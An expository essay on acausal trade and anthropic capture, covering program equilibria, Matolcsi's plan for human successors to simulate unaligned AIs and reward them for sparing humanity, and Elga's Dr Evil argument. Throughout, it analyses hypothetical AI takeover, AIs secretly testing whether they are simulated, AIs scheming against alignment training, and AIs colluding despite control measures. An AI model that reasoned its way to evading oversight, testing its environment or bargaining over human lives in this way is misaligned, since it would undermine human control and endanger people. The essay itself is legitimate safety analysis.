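Suppose each side simply picks a share to give. The maximiser gets more paperclips by giving humans nothing, whatever the successors give, since each 1% of its resources that it keeps adds 0.009 to its value. The successors likewise do better by keeping everything, whatever the maximiser gives. The only equilibrium is for both to give nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players choose how much to cooperate.

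A deal can be stable only if what each side gives depends on what the other would give. Even then, not trading is also an equilibrium, in which each side correctly expects the other to give nothing. The successors can't gain by offering to pay if the maximiser will give nothing whatever they do, and the maximiser can't gain by sparing anyone if the successors will never pay.

### Programs that read each other

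In an ordinary game played only once, a player can't make its choice depend on the other's, because both choose at the same time. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, removed this limit by having the players submit programs that choose for them. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

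In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can hand in a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Anyone who hands in something else will meet with defection, so neither player gains by changing. For the trade, both sides have to submit the same text but do different things, so the text needs instructions for each role:

- If the other program's text differs from this one, give nothing.
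- If the texts match and this program is acting for the successors, give 50% of their resources to paperclips.
- If the texts match and this program is acting for the maximiser, give 1% of its resources to humans.

When both sides run this program, the maximiser's value is 0.941 and the humans' value is 0.161. If the maximiser switches to any other program, the successors give it nothing and it gets at most 0.9. If the successors switch, they get at most 0.1. The program would be just as stable if the successors gave any share between 9% and 99% instead of 50%.

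Tennenholtz proved a general version of this result. A player's threat point is the best payoff it can get when all the others are trying to keep its payoff low. The theorem shows that any outcome the players can reach by choosing their strategies independently is stable under some set of programs, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results about games that the same players play repeatedly.

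The stable outcomes can be very lopsided. Oesterheld gave an example in *49*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). Two players each choose between giving the other player $3 (cooperating) and giving themselves $1 (defecting). Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. But it is also stable for one player to cooperate every time and the other only 60% of the time. The more generous player then gets $1.80 on average and the other gets $3.40. The generous player has no reason to change programs, because it would then get at most $1. The other player could cut its cooperation to just over a third of the time, and the generous one would still prefer the deal to no deal.

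In the trade model, the threat points are the same as the disagreement point (what each side gets with no deal), because the worst that either side can do is give nothing. The possible outcomes are worse if the maximiser can also harm the humans in its worlds. If it can cause harm that the successors count as a loss of 0.05, their threat point falls from 0.1 to 0.05. It would then be stable for the successors to give up 64% of their resources just so that the maximiser harms no one. That would leave them with 0.06, which is less than the 0.1 they would have if neither side did anything.

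A stable deal can also be worse for both sides than another possible deal. Suppose the successors give 50% in return for a 1% concession. Both sides would do better if the successors gave 95% for a 5% concession, a deal worth 0.950 to the maximiser and 0.224 to humans. The smaller deal is still stable because neither side can move to the larger one alone.

A bigger practical problem is that the texts have to match exactly. If one program is "cooperate if the texts are the same, otherwise defect" and the other is "defect if the texts are different, otherwise cooperate", each would defect against the other, even though they mean the same thing. An extra space in one program would have the same effect. Traders in separate universes can't talk beforehand to agree on a text.

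Checking the other program for particular words is no safer. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs did this. He thought the winner had contained such words and defected anyway.

### Programs that work out what the other will do

A program can avoid this problem by checking the other program's behaviour instead of its exact text. For example, it could search for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program will cooperate too. This is easy to prove against a copy of itself, even one with extra spaces in its code, because both halves of the statement mean the same thing.

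A less obvious design searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate, without the "if". Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs can find the proof and so cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

The theorem applies equally to bad outcomes. If two programs each search for a proof that the other will defect, and defect if they find one, they will both defect. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, the programmer has to make the program try the good outcome first. In a trade with many possible prices, the programmer would also have to decide which price to try first.

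Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a program such as a large neural network. It may be more practical to run the other program and see what it does.

The simplest version runs the other program and copies its choice. This works if only one side does it, but if both do, the maximiser's program runs the successors' program, which runs the maximiser's program, and so on forever. Alexander's two players with perfect simulations of each other's brains have the same problem if they rely on simulation alone, because each simulated player is also simulating the other.

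*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by adding a little randomness. Oesterheld's program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. Every level of simulation has a chance ε of stopping, so the chain eventually ends with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 if ε is 5%. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one running it copies that choice, and so on back to the start. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which you cooperate in the first round and then copy your opponent's last move.

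The successors' program would give the maximiser 50% unconditionally with probability ε. Otherwise it would run the maximiser's program and give 50% only if that program gave humans 1%. A maximiser that never gave anything would still gain 0.05 × ε on average, while one that traded honestly would gain 0.05 − 0.009 = 0.041. Cheating is therefore better for the maximiser only if ε is above 82%. Successors dealing with a maximiser that runs the matching program would gain by cheating if ε were above about 67%, so neither side gains by cheating when ε is small.

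Near the ends of the price range, ε has to be smaller. At a price of 10%, the maximiser barely gains from the deal and will cheat if ε is above 10%. At 9.1%, it will cheat if ε is above about 1.1%, so keeping it honest takes at least 90 simulations on average. But any price that benefits both sides is stable for some ε.

These programs depend much less on how their partners are written. Oesterheld told Filan that he was "pretty sure" they would even cooperate with programs that search for proofs. But the two sides' programs still need compatible terms. Suppose the successors' program gives 30% for a 1% concession, while the maximiser's program gives 1% only in return for at least 50%. With ε at 5%, the maximiser gives humans something only 5% of the time, and the successors give something just under 10% of the time. The rest of the time neither side gives anything, although both would have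 gained from exchanging 1% for either 30% or 50%.

Filan objected that the copying program also cooperates with anything that would have cooperated anyway. Oesterheld's example was a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Human successors who used such a program would make paperclips even for a maximiser that would have spared humans anyway. To avoid this, they would need to simulate what the maximiser does if they make paperclips and what it does if they don't. Running two simulations at every level quickly leads to an enormous number of them.

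The same thing happens with more than two traders. If each program has to simulate two others, every simulation starts almost two more on average. Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is below one half, the chance that the simulations ever finish is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% when ε is 5%.

In their solution, each program first chooses at random how many levels of simulation to run. It then simulates the others, changing their random numbers to put them on lower levels, and a program on the lowest level acts without simulating anyone. The process works like a repeated game in which each player can respond to everything in earlier rounds. A simulated program can't tell how many levels are above it, so it can't choose to cooperate only when it is being simulated.

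The outcomes such programs can achieve depend on whether they share a source of randomness. Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for programs that all receive the same sequence of random numbers. Any outcome the players can reach is stable under some set of these programs, as long as each player gets strictly more than its threat point. Traders in separate universes have no such shared source. They could both use the digits of π instead, but then either side could work out in advance how many levels of simulation there would be and cheat only on the top one, which nobody simulates.

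Without shared randomness, programs that work only by simulation cannot reach some of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If the other two both hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer doesn't help.

With shared randomness, the two honest pirates could coordinate, and cooperation would be stable. Without it, each one detects the cheating separately, so often only one of them hires a lawyer. A pirate playing against the paper's programs can run off three quarters of the time and still make at least 10.66 pieces on average, which is more than it would make by cooperating.

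This doesn't affect the trade model, because Cooper and colleagues also prove that the full range is available without shared randomness if each player's payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on only one player's action. The successors' payoff is the value of what they keep plus the value of what the maximiser gives them, and the maximiser's payoff splits up in the same way. The theorem applies only to games with a finite number of choices, so the shares would have to come in steps, such as whole percentages.

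The result would not apply if the successors mainly wanted humanity to survive *somewhere*, because the value of sparing the humans in the maximiser's worlds would then depend on how well humans were doing in the successors' own. But under the model's assumptions, every price between 9% and 99% is stable even with these more robust programs. The two sides would need something else, such as a focal point, to settle on one.

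### Predicting a partner nobody has observed

In all these theorems, each program receives the other's code. Humans have no code that anyone could run. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that institutions come closer to having it, because their laws and constitutions are public, and a rule like "we don't negotiate with terrorists" is a bit like a line of source code. Human successors might hand their decisions to AI systems and publish the code. But the code would not reach another universe, so the maximiser would still have to predict what it does.

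That prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the price is 50%. The maximiser gains from a policy of giving humans 1% if that policy raises the successors' chance of paying by more than 18 percentage points. The successors gain from a policy of paying if it raises the maximiser's chance of giving by more than about 33 points. In the counterfactual mugging, a difference of one point was enough to justify paying. The trade needs much better predictions because what each side receives is worth only a few times what it gives up.

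Such a link could exist without either side simulating the other, provided they reason in similar ways. Oesterheld adapts a game from Hofstadter in which 20 people each choose between taking $5 and giving $2 to each of the other 19. Each person gets $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes. Giving has the higher expected payoff if your giving makes each of the others at least 14 percentage points more likely to give. Hofstadter chose people who thought alike, whereas a paperclip maximiser and human successors have very different goals and origins. Oesterheld argues that agents with different values can still reason alike about whether to cooperate. This is plausible for two superintelligences that have both studied decision theory, but it's hard to say whether the link would be as strong as 18 or 33 points.

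Each side has to know something about how the other will behave. Suppose the maximiser can predict the successors, but they know nothing about how it will behave. They would give it the same amount whether or not it spared humans, so it would have no reason to spare them. Present-day humans would be in this position, which is why their successors make the trade instead.

Oesterheld expects our descendants to be smarter than us and so better at working out how to benefit agents elsewhere. But even a superintelligence would have very little evidence about a particular mind in another universe, so it would have to start from general knowledge about how civilisations develop and what kinds of AI they build.

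The successors would also have to give more if they were unsure what the maximiser wants. Suppose they narrow it down to ten possible goals and divide what they give equally among them, but only one of the ten belongs to an AI that actually exists. That AI receives a tenth of the total, so to get a 1% concession the successors have to give more than 90% of their resources, which is just within their limit of 99%. With eleven possible goals, they would have to give more than 99%, so no deal works. The elevenfold range of acceptable amounts therefore also limits how much of what they give can be wasted.

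Smaller deals can work with more waste. If only a hundredth of what the successors spend goes towards something the maximiser wants, they can still get a very small concession. But this 100-fold increase in waste shrinks the largest possible concession about 330-fold, from about 11% of the maximiser's resources to about 0.03%.

If many agents are trading with each other and half of them drop out, the others get less in return for each favour they do, so some favours are no longer worth doing. If each remaining agent then does half as many, the total number of favours falls to a quarter. Writers on acausal trade call this a "double decrease". The same effect works in reverse if more agents join.

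Acausal trade might have few participants. The agents might be so different from each other that it's almost impossible to work out which ones exist, their goals might conflict, or they might disagree about what counts as a fair deal. But there may be so many possible agents that a lot of trade happens anyway. In either case, each agent can only guess which others exist, and will never meet them to check.

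Some AIs might not trade because their designers have prevented it. Some proposals for controlling AI depend on different AIs not cooperating, so *Acausal trade barriers* suggests a way to stop them from trading. Clippy's goal is normally just to maximise the number of paperclips. The designer changes this goal so that it subtracts the number of paperclips Clippy would expect to exist if it had never been switched on.

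If Clippy and Stapley cooperate, Stapley makes ten paperclips. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is switched on, so it would have made them even if Clippy were off, and Clippy scores 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip and scores 1. If Stapley's goal is changed in the same way, both prefer to defect. One commenter worried that such an AI might replace other paperclip makers with its own subagents so that their paperclips would count.

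A maximiser with this kind of goal wouldn't care about the paperclips that human successors make in other worlds, because the successors would have made the same number if the maximiser had never been switched on. If AI developers used this method to stop their systems from colluding, and one of those systems took over anyway, it would have no reason to spare humans in exchange for paperclips in other worlds.

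## Human successors who simulate an AI and pay it for sparing humans

A maximiser that follows causal decision theory has no reason to trade with worlds it cannot affect. It might still spare humans if it thought it could be in a simulation run by human successors, because in that case its choice would affect what they gave it.

### From deterrence to anthropic capture

Rolf Nelson suggested this in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. He imagined two possible futures for 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI. In the other, a rogue AI is about to kill everyone by turning the Earth into computers to calculate some number to 400 decimal places.

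In 2007, Nelson proposed making a public promise that he would keep only in the first future. Once things had settled down, he would ask the friendly AI to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished its calculation. If it rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let it finish. The rogue AI in the other future could read the promise on the internet and would not know whether it was the original or the copy.

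Nelson offered both a reward and a punishment, although the punishment was only to deny the AI the result it wanted. In a second version, the friendly AI would work out which promise would have been most effective in 2007, and Nelson would act as if he had made it.

*Things that could go wrong* (Nelson, 2007) describes the idea as a possible last line of defence and lists ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or its programmers might have built in the assumption that its world is real. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (Nelson, 2012) gives a longer list. Nelson's blog notes that Elga described a similar case with humans in 2004, in which someone makes an exact duplicate of the villain Dr Evil and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, since he might be the duplicate, but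 was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion. Turchin's message to future AIs later included a section called "Rolf Nelson's attack".

Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum defines it as a way of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation, and so tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. Bostrom thought it would work best on young AIs. Simulating a superintelligence that uses a small part of one planet takes far less computing power than simulating one that has spread across galaxies, so there could be many more simulations of young AIs.

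He also thought the effect would depend on the AI's goal. Suppose an AI wants exactly 45 virtual paperclips. It can get them inside a simulation, so if it thinks it is probably in one, it will mostly care about what the simulators reward. It might cooperate even if it is in base reality and could take over the world. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can achieve very little in a simulation compared with base reality, so it may act as if its world were real even if it thinks that unlikely.

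Nelson's rogue AI is of the first type. A calculation done inside a simulation is still a real calculation, so he could reward the copy just by leaving it running. A paperclip maximiser would need a reward outside the simulation.

### Matolcsi's proposal

Matolcsi (2024) proposes that kind of reward in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He was replying to Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who had argued on LessWrong that decision theory would not save humanity from a hostile superintelligence.

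Matolcsi imagines a future in which humans have built an aligned superintelligence and spread across a large part of the universe. They use a small fraction of their resources to simulate many societies that are about to build AGI. Each simulation has to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world but has not yet built far smarter successors. If no computer simulation is good enough, the human successors could use real planets surrounded by fake stars, where life evolves and builds AI while tiny robots monitor them.

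If an unaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the successors watch what it does next. To earn a reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leave the humans unharmed, and then change its own code so that it will never harm them. It must also let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, interfering only as far as necessary to stop them from wiping themselves out with new technology.

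An AI that spares the humans receives ten planets in the successors' own universe. It can use them as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. The successors stop an AI that harms the humans, and the best it can then expect is a server to run on.

An AI also loses the reward if, before changing its code, it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. Without this rule, the offer would protect only simulated people, because an AI could find out first and then kill the humans if it was in base reality. An AI that knew it was in base reality would be like someone in the counterfactual mugging who has already seen the coin land on tails.

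Forbidden tests include building much smarter successors, starting to colonise space on a large scale, and running huge computations to see whether the simulators can keep up. Someone raised the last of these with Nelson by email in 2007, as a way for an AI to check whether the resources to simulate it existed. Once the AI has bound itself, it can do any of these. As it spreads through space, it will become increasingly confident that its world is real, because few simulators would bother to simulate so much of a universe, but by then it can no longer harm the humans.

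The AI may find it difficult to make a lasting change to its own code. It has to be sure that every later version of itself will keep the promise, which is a form of the alignment problem that its creators failed to solve. The successors would let it take as long as it needs. Matolcsi thinks the AI would lose little by working on this problem, since it should solve it anyway before building anything smarter than itself.

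### When sparing humans pays

Suppose the AI values planets linearly, and sparing humans means giving up one planet. In a simulation, the Earth is not a real planet, so the AI loses nothing by sparing it.

| | If the AI is in a simulation | If the AI is in base reality |
|---|---|---|
| **It spares humans** | 10 planets | 0 planets |
| **It takes the Earth** | 0 planets | 1 planet |

If the chance that the AI is in a simulation is *s*, sparing humans is worth 10*s* planets on average and taking the Earth is worth 1 − *s*. Sparing them is better when 10*s* > 1 − *s*, which means *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the successors offer *N* planets instead of ten, the threshold is 1/(*N* + 1). With 100 planets, it would be about 1%.

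This calculation works even for a causal decision theorist, which Matolcsi considers the main reason to run real simulations instead of relying on prediction. He thinks the first AI to take over might well follow something like causal decision theory, as he believes many people do. Critics doubt that the simulations add anything to an ordinary acausal trade.

The AI would still like to test in secret whether it is in a simulation. Suppose *s* is 0.5, so that it is equally likely to be in a simulation or in base reality. An undetected test would gain it half a planet on average, because it could take the Earth if it turned out to be in base reality. If it is in a simulation and the successors catch it testing, it loses ten planets. Testing is therefore a bad idea if the successors would catch more than 10% of tests done in a simulation. Successors who can inspect everything the AI computes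 should catch it more often than that, unless it can learn the answer by thinking in ways that look innocent.

### Why this is acausal trade

Matolcsi writes that, as far as he can tell, his plan is basically what people mean by acausal trade between worlds where humans solve alignment and worlds where AI takes over. An AI in base reality that spares humans never receives the payment itself. Human successors in another world pay its simulated counterpart in planets, which become paperclips in that world.

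The numbers are the same too. Suppose worlds controlled by human successors have weight *p*, and the successors in each run one simulation. A policy of sparing humans gains a maximiser ten planets in worlds of weight *p* and loses it one planet in worlds of weight 1 − *p*. The exchange condition is 10*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above 1/11.

This also shows that Matolcsi's title is misleading, as he admits in a footnote. Humans in luckier worlds give the AI planets that they "could otherwise fill with wonder and joy" in exchange for the survival of humans in unluckier ones, so the AI isn't tricked into giving something up for nothing.

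A total utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible and so values each extra planet equally. They would gain from this deal only if *p* were below 1/11, and the maximiser would refuse in exactly those cases. Matolcsi supports the trade because he also gives weight to common-sense morality. He doesn't want an AI to kill his friends and their children, and the first planet matters far more for preventing that than the next ten.

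### What he would pay for

He also lists what he personally would pay if he were one of the simulators:

| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves humans alive and free on Earth | 10 planets |
| Also makes improvements that he would approve of and the inhabitants don't really object to | 10 more planets |
| Kills some people during its takeover | 10 planets, less a deduction in proportion to the number killed |
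| Permanently leaves at least some humans alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone physically but runs their uploaded minds in a virtual world | 2 planets, if the uploads have experiences like those of the originals |

The last row weakens the first row's incentive to leave people physically alive. Uploaded minds might take up almost no space, so an AI that uploaded everyone could keep nearly the whole Earth and still get two planets if it was in a simulation. Leaving people physically alive instead would gain it eight more planets in a simulation but lose it one in base reality, so doing that is worthwhile only if *s* is above 1/9, rather than 1/11.

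The AI has to guess how much the simulators will reward each action, since they won't communicate with it until it has acted. Soares objects that we don't know how to specify what we really want. Matolcsi answers that the AI only has to predict what the simulators will reward, much as it learned to predict what would earn a good rating during training. For the same reason, he keeps the request simple, asking only that people stay alive and be left to run their own affairs, rather than for the best possible future.

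If the AI doesn't want planets at all, the offer changes. An AI might care only about its own survival, or about finishing some large but limited task. One more planet in base reality is then worth very little to it, while the simulators can decide whether it survives. Matolcsi thinks humans could ask such an AI to hand power to a new AI that is aligned with them, as long as the new AI protects the old one and leaves it room to finish its task. The simulators would reward its behaviour with different chances of survival:

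| What the AI does | Chance that it survives or finishes its task |
|---|---|
| Hands power to an AI aligned with humans | 100% |
| Keeps power but guarantees humans' safety and freedom | 50% |
| Harms humans unnecessarily | at most 25% |

Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that it is in a simulation or in base reality. It should spare humans as long as doing so lowers its chance of survival in base reality by less than 25 percentage points. It should also hand over power as long as this lowers its chance by less than another 50 points. If it puts the chance of a simulation at only 1/11, those limits fall to 2.5 and 5 points. Sparing humans might still be within the limit, but handing over power might not be, because the AI would have to trust its replacement to protect it.

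Matolcsi adds a rule to avoid encouraging takeovers. If a simulated AI chooses not to scheme and lets its developers train it to be aligned, the simulators will save a copy from before the training changed its goals. They will later revive that copy and reward it at least as well as they would an AI that took over and then handed power back.

Matolcsi leaves an AI that behaves badly some chance of survival, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the offer isn't a threat. An AI might have a policy of ignoring threats or retaliating against them, which Nelson had listed as a way his own plan could fail. A commenter on Matolcsi's post warned that adult superintelligences would probably retaliate against anyone who had fooled them when they were young. Matolcsi replied that he always offers the simulated AI something it would be glad to have, so it has no reason to retaliate. That seems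 right for a paperclip maximiser, which gets ten real planets or at worst a server. It is less clear for an AI that gets an even chance of survival after treating humans well, since it might otherwise have ruled a real universe.

### The cost of delay

The AI would probably give up far more than one planet by sparing humans. It would build its first factories on Earth and launch its first probes from there, and using the planet as efficiently as possible would probably make it uninhabitable for humans. Sparing them could therefore slow the AI's expansion into space, while the expansion of the universe continually carries distant galaxies out of its reach.

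Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Ten planets are worth almost nothing compared with three galaxies.

Aliens could increase the loss from a delay, because they may take regions that the AI would have reached first without the delay. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, they would already have taken the Earth. With a year's delay, the AI would then lose at most about one part in 100 million of what it could reach. The volume lost might be about three times that, because reducing a sphere's radius by a small percentage reduces its volume by about three times that percentage.

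So if a simulated AI cares about delay, Matolcsi would have the simulators find out how much it expects to lose and promise it considerably more. He thinks enough people care about the survival of their friends and families to raise about one part in 10 million of humanity's future resources, ten times his upper estimate of the loss from one year's delay. On Ord's figures, about 15 billion galaxies are reachable, so the payment could be as much as 1,500 galaxies rather than ten planets. Whether successors would have enough resources also depends on how many worlds they have to pay for, and Soares is much more pessimistic about that.

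The delay might also be short. A careful AI should spend time working out how to keep its probes under control before it launches them, and it could build its factories on Mars while it thought. Some AIs may not care about a few stars at the edge of the universe.

But sparing humans also carries small risks for the AI. *Alignment by default*, another LessWrong post on simulations, points out that living humans might fight back or build a rival AI, and that a slower start leaves more time for aliens or a nearby supernova to destroy everything. If the AI thinks it is very unlikely to be in a simulation, these risks could easily outweigh the reward. They would matter less to an AI that could quickly take complete control of the solar system, so a more powerful AI might be more likely to spare us.

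### Would the AI expect a reward?

The AI must also think that it could be in a simulation and that the simulators would want it to spare humans. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disputes both assumptions, though in response to a different plan, in which today's developers train an AI in a series of larger and larger simulations. It argues that an AI could tell these simulations from the real world, which is enormously detailed and contains an explanation of how the AI came to exist. The AI could also make superhumanly clever trades on the stock market and watch for a billion intelligent trades in response, which its developers would find very hard to fake.

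Matolcsi agrees that people today couldn't fool a superintelligence, but his simulators have the resources of many galaxies and superintelligences of their own. They could interfere with the AI's senses and even its thinking, though he has ethical doubts about the latter. The AI also couldn't know how much computing power is available outside the simulation, where even the laws of physics might be different.

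The second doubt is harder to answer. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that a superintelligence might worry about a greater power beyond its universe, but finds no particular reason to think that such a power would care about humans, and suggests that an alien might instead be upset if the AI didn't kill them. Matolcsi admits that the AI might think of so many possible simulators that it gives up on pleasing any of them. He considers this unlikely because an AI that asks who would simulate the Earth just before the arrival of superintelligence will quickly think of the Earth's own descendants, and the ones aligned with humans have at least as much reason to do so as the others.

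Simulators who don't care whether the AI spares humans give it no reason to kill them, because in their simulations it neither gains nor loses by sparing them. Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance to base reality, 30% to a simulation run for research by something like Miller and Turchin's maximiser, and 10% to one run by people who would give it ten planets for sparing humans. Sparing them gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 planet on average and loses 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the AI should still do it. A 5% chance of a simulator who would give it ten planets for killing humans would reduce the gain to 0.5, and the AI would take the Earth. Matolcsi's case is strongest on this point, because some people have publicly offered to reward an AI for sparing humans, while nobody is known to have offered to reward one for killing them.

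An AI could also ignore the argument. Matolcsi guesses that such a mind wouldn't be capable of taking over the world, but he concedes that some shrewd politicians would never take a simulation argument seriously. Nelson pointed out in 2012 that humans never change their behaviour because of such arguments, and that the reason might apply to other minds too. Matolcsi himself is an example, since he thinks we are probably in a simulation but tentatively concludes that this shouldn't affect what we do. He says the AI's situation is different because it would have a good guess about what its simulators want, and we don't.

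In proto.life's article about Turchin's letter, *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, the physicist Stephen Holler says that an AI that knew humans were just code would have no compelling reason to spare them. The humans themselves give it no such reason, but Matolcsi's AI spares them for the planets it would get in return.

### Goals that humans would refuse to serve

The successors can pay a paperclip maximiser because paperclips are harmless, but an AI trained on human writing may well have strong preferences about people or animals. Matolcsi wouldn't mind giving planets to an AI that wanted to fill them with rats on heroin, but some goals would be so cruel that handing over ten planets would be an atrocity.

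In such cases he would look for a substitute. If an AI loved hunting foxes, the successors could give it 30 planets instead of ten if it hunted only robot foxes that feel nothing. They might also give a lot to an AI that promised not to do the worst things it wanted to do, since it might otherwise do them throughout the universe in base reality. He accepts that no compromise will be possible with some AIs, because they would have nothing to gain by sparing humans even if they were sure they were in a simulation.

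The simulators' own morals create a related problem. Matolcsi wants everyone they create to end up glad to exist. But an AI might find its life a constant misery and still badly want to keep making paperclips. It could reason that decent people would never have created it in a simulation, conclude that it is in base reality, and kill everyone. Matolcsi would keep the principle and accept this risk, which he thinks is small. An AI could also create a miserable creature on purpose to see whether anyone stepped in, but that would count as forbidden testing.

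For the same reason, the successors couldn't refuse to simulate conscious AIs. If they did, a conscious AI would know that its world was real. The simulated AI may therefore be able to suffer, and Matolcsi thinks the successors would have duties to it even if it behaved badly.

The successors have more choice about the simulated humans. Matolcsi would prefer these to have no inner experience, or to be played by willing actors from outside the simulation. If the AI would notice such substitutes, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough that even those who had suffered badly would be grateful to have lived. He recognises that not everyone thinks an afterlife can make up for such suffering. Nelson's 2012 list includes the possibility that a future society's ethics would forbid these simulations.

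### Deaths during the takeover

Even an AI that accepts the offer may kill a lot of people before it has secured control. Matolcsi's deduction for deaths gives it a reason to avoid pointless killing, but can reduce its payment by at most eight planets. If there are 15 billion reachable galaxies, raising its chance of winning them by one in 15 billion is worth a whole galaxy on average. So Matolcsi expects the AI wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but the offer wouldn't stop it from bombing the United States if this helped it win. He quotes an estimate that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. A larger payment would allow a larger deduction, but the deduction would have to be measured in galaxies to outweigh even a tiny increase in the AI's chance of winning.

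### Can people today commit their successors?

Matolcsi wrote the post mainly to give a future AI evidence that people like us would keep their side of the bargain. He promised to put a lot of his own resources into the simulations if he lives to see a good future, and encouraged others to do the same. Michael Vassar had already commented on Nelson's 2007 list that we might be incapable of making the necessary commitment. Nelson later called this a possible "credibility gap", because people might lose the desire to follow through, or might keep a vague promise in a convenient way that achieved nothing.

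In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, advised against committing to the scheme now. He thought acausal trade could be very dangerous, so it would be better to promise only to think the argument through after superintelligence arrives, and to act on it if it still seems good.

Matolcsi replied that he feared exactly this kind of careful thinking. He is afraid now that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a tiny part of the universe to prevent it seems an obviously good trade. A million years after a happy outcome, his future self might feel no such fear and might decide that ten planets are too much to give up for one. He described the promise as his present self "yelling" at that future self to keep the bargain anyway. He agreed that a promise without exceptions would be unwise, because nobody yet knows how to handle blackmail between worlds.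 Instead he suggested promising to go ahead if no serious new drawbacks appear and the trade-off still looks roughly as it did in 2024.

Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory, objected that neither kind of promise is a real commitment, because nothing we do today can bind people after superintelligence arrives. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, but the adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi conceded that he couldn't bind anyone. But he thought the adult would usually pay if the child had solemnly promised only one hundred-millionth of the fortune, and he was asking for no more than that.

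Dai doubted this too. Today, an adult might pay from a sense that we may owe something to our former selves, but people in the distant future will probably have settled whether we do. Money is also worth less to us as we get more of it, because we run out of good ways to spend it. Future utilitarians who turned resources directly into what they value would not run out, so a hundred-millionth of their resources would matter much more to them than the same share does to a rich person now.

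The successors' position is harder than the AI's in one respect. The AI can spare humans for ordinary causal reasons, because it doesn't know whether it is in a simulation. The successors already know that they won, so they are like the person in the counterfactual mugging who has seen the coin land tails. Updateless decision theory might still tell them to pay, but even Dai no longer fully endorses it. He wrote that if his future self follows something like it, that will be because it seems right then, not because of an earlier promise.

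Turchin replied to Dai that a young AI won't know whether the successors will pay either, so it might put the chance at 50%, and the deal would still be worth taking. If half of the human worlds pay ten planets, the AI gains when human worlds have a total weight above 1/6, compared with 1/11 if they all pay. If human and AI worlds have equal weight, the AI gains when more than 10% of the human worlds pay. Another commenter thought a commitment was needed only under fairly narrow assumptions.

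A promise made today can therefore help only as evidence of what the successors will do. Matolcsi expects that not everyone would have to keep it, because a few people who remember the danger could provide the resources for the simulations on their own. They would need to own a share of the universe, and the rest of humanity would have to let them use it for paperclips.

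## Whether the number of simulations matters

Matolcsi wants human successors to run so many simulations of AI takeovers that a real AI would think it was probably in one. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a simpler case, with one villain, Dr Evil, and one copy of him.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Dr Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a letter saying that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr Evil, including reading the same letter. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr Evil knows that the Force never lies.

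Dr Evil doesn't care what happens to his duplicates, but he might be one. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that he is Dr Evil or Dup. Surrendering then has a 50% chance of saving him from torture and a 50% chance of ruining his plans, so he should surrender if torture would be worse than losing the plans. Even a selfish causal decision theorist can accept this, because if he is Dup, his surrender causes the Force to treat him well. More duplicates would make the threat stronger. With 100, he should surrender even if the punishment is only slightly more than a hundredth as bad as losing his plans.

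The 50% comes from what Elga calls the indifference principle. Under this principle, if you are sure that several people in your world, or one person at several times, are in a state that feels exactly like yours, you should think you are equally likely to be any one of them. The principle applies only within a single possible world. It doesn't commit you to the view, which Elga calls absurd, that you are as likely to be a brain in a vat in some other possible world as an ordinary person in this one.

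His argument for the principle uses a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Whoever wakes up could be in any of four situations: heads and Al, heads and the duplicate, tails and Al, or tails and the duplicate. The argument has three premises:

1. His confidence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learns that he is Al, it should stay at 10%, because the coin has nothing to do with who he is.
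3. If he learns only that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, it should again be 10%.

The second premise implies that "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and the third implies that "tails and the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and Al". So the two tails situations are equally likely, at 45% each. The two heads situations get 5% each, so he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

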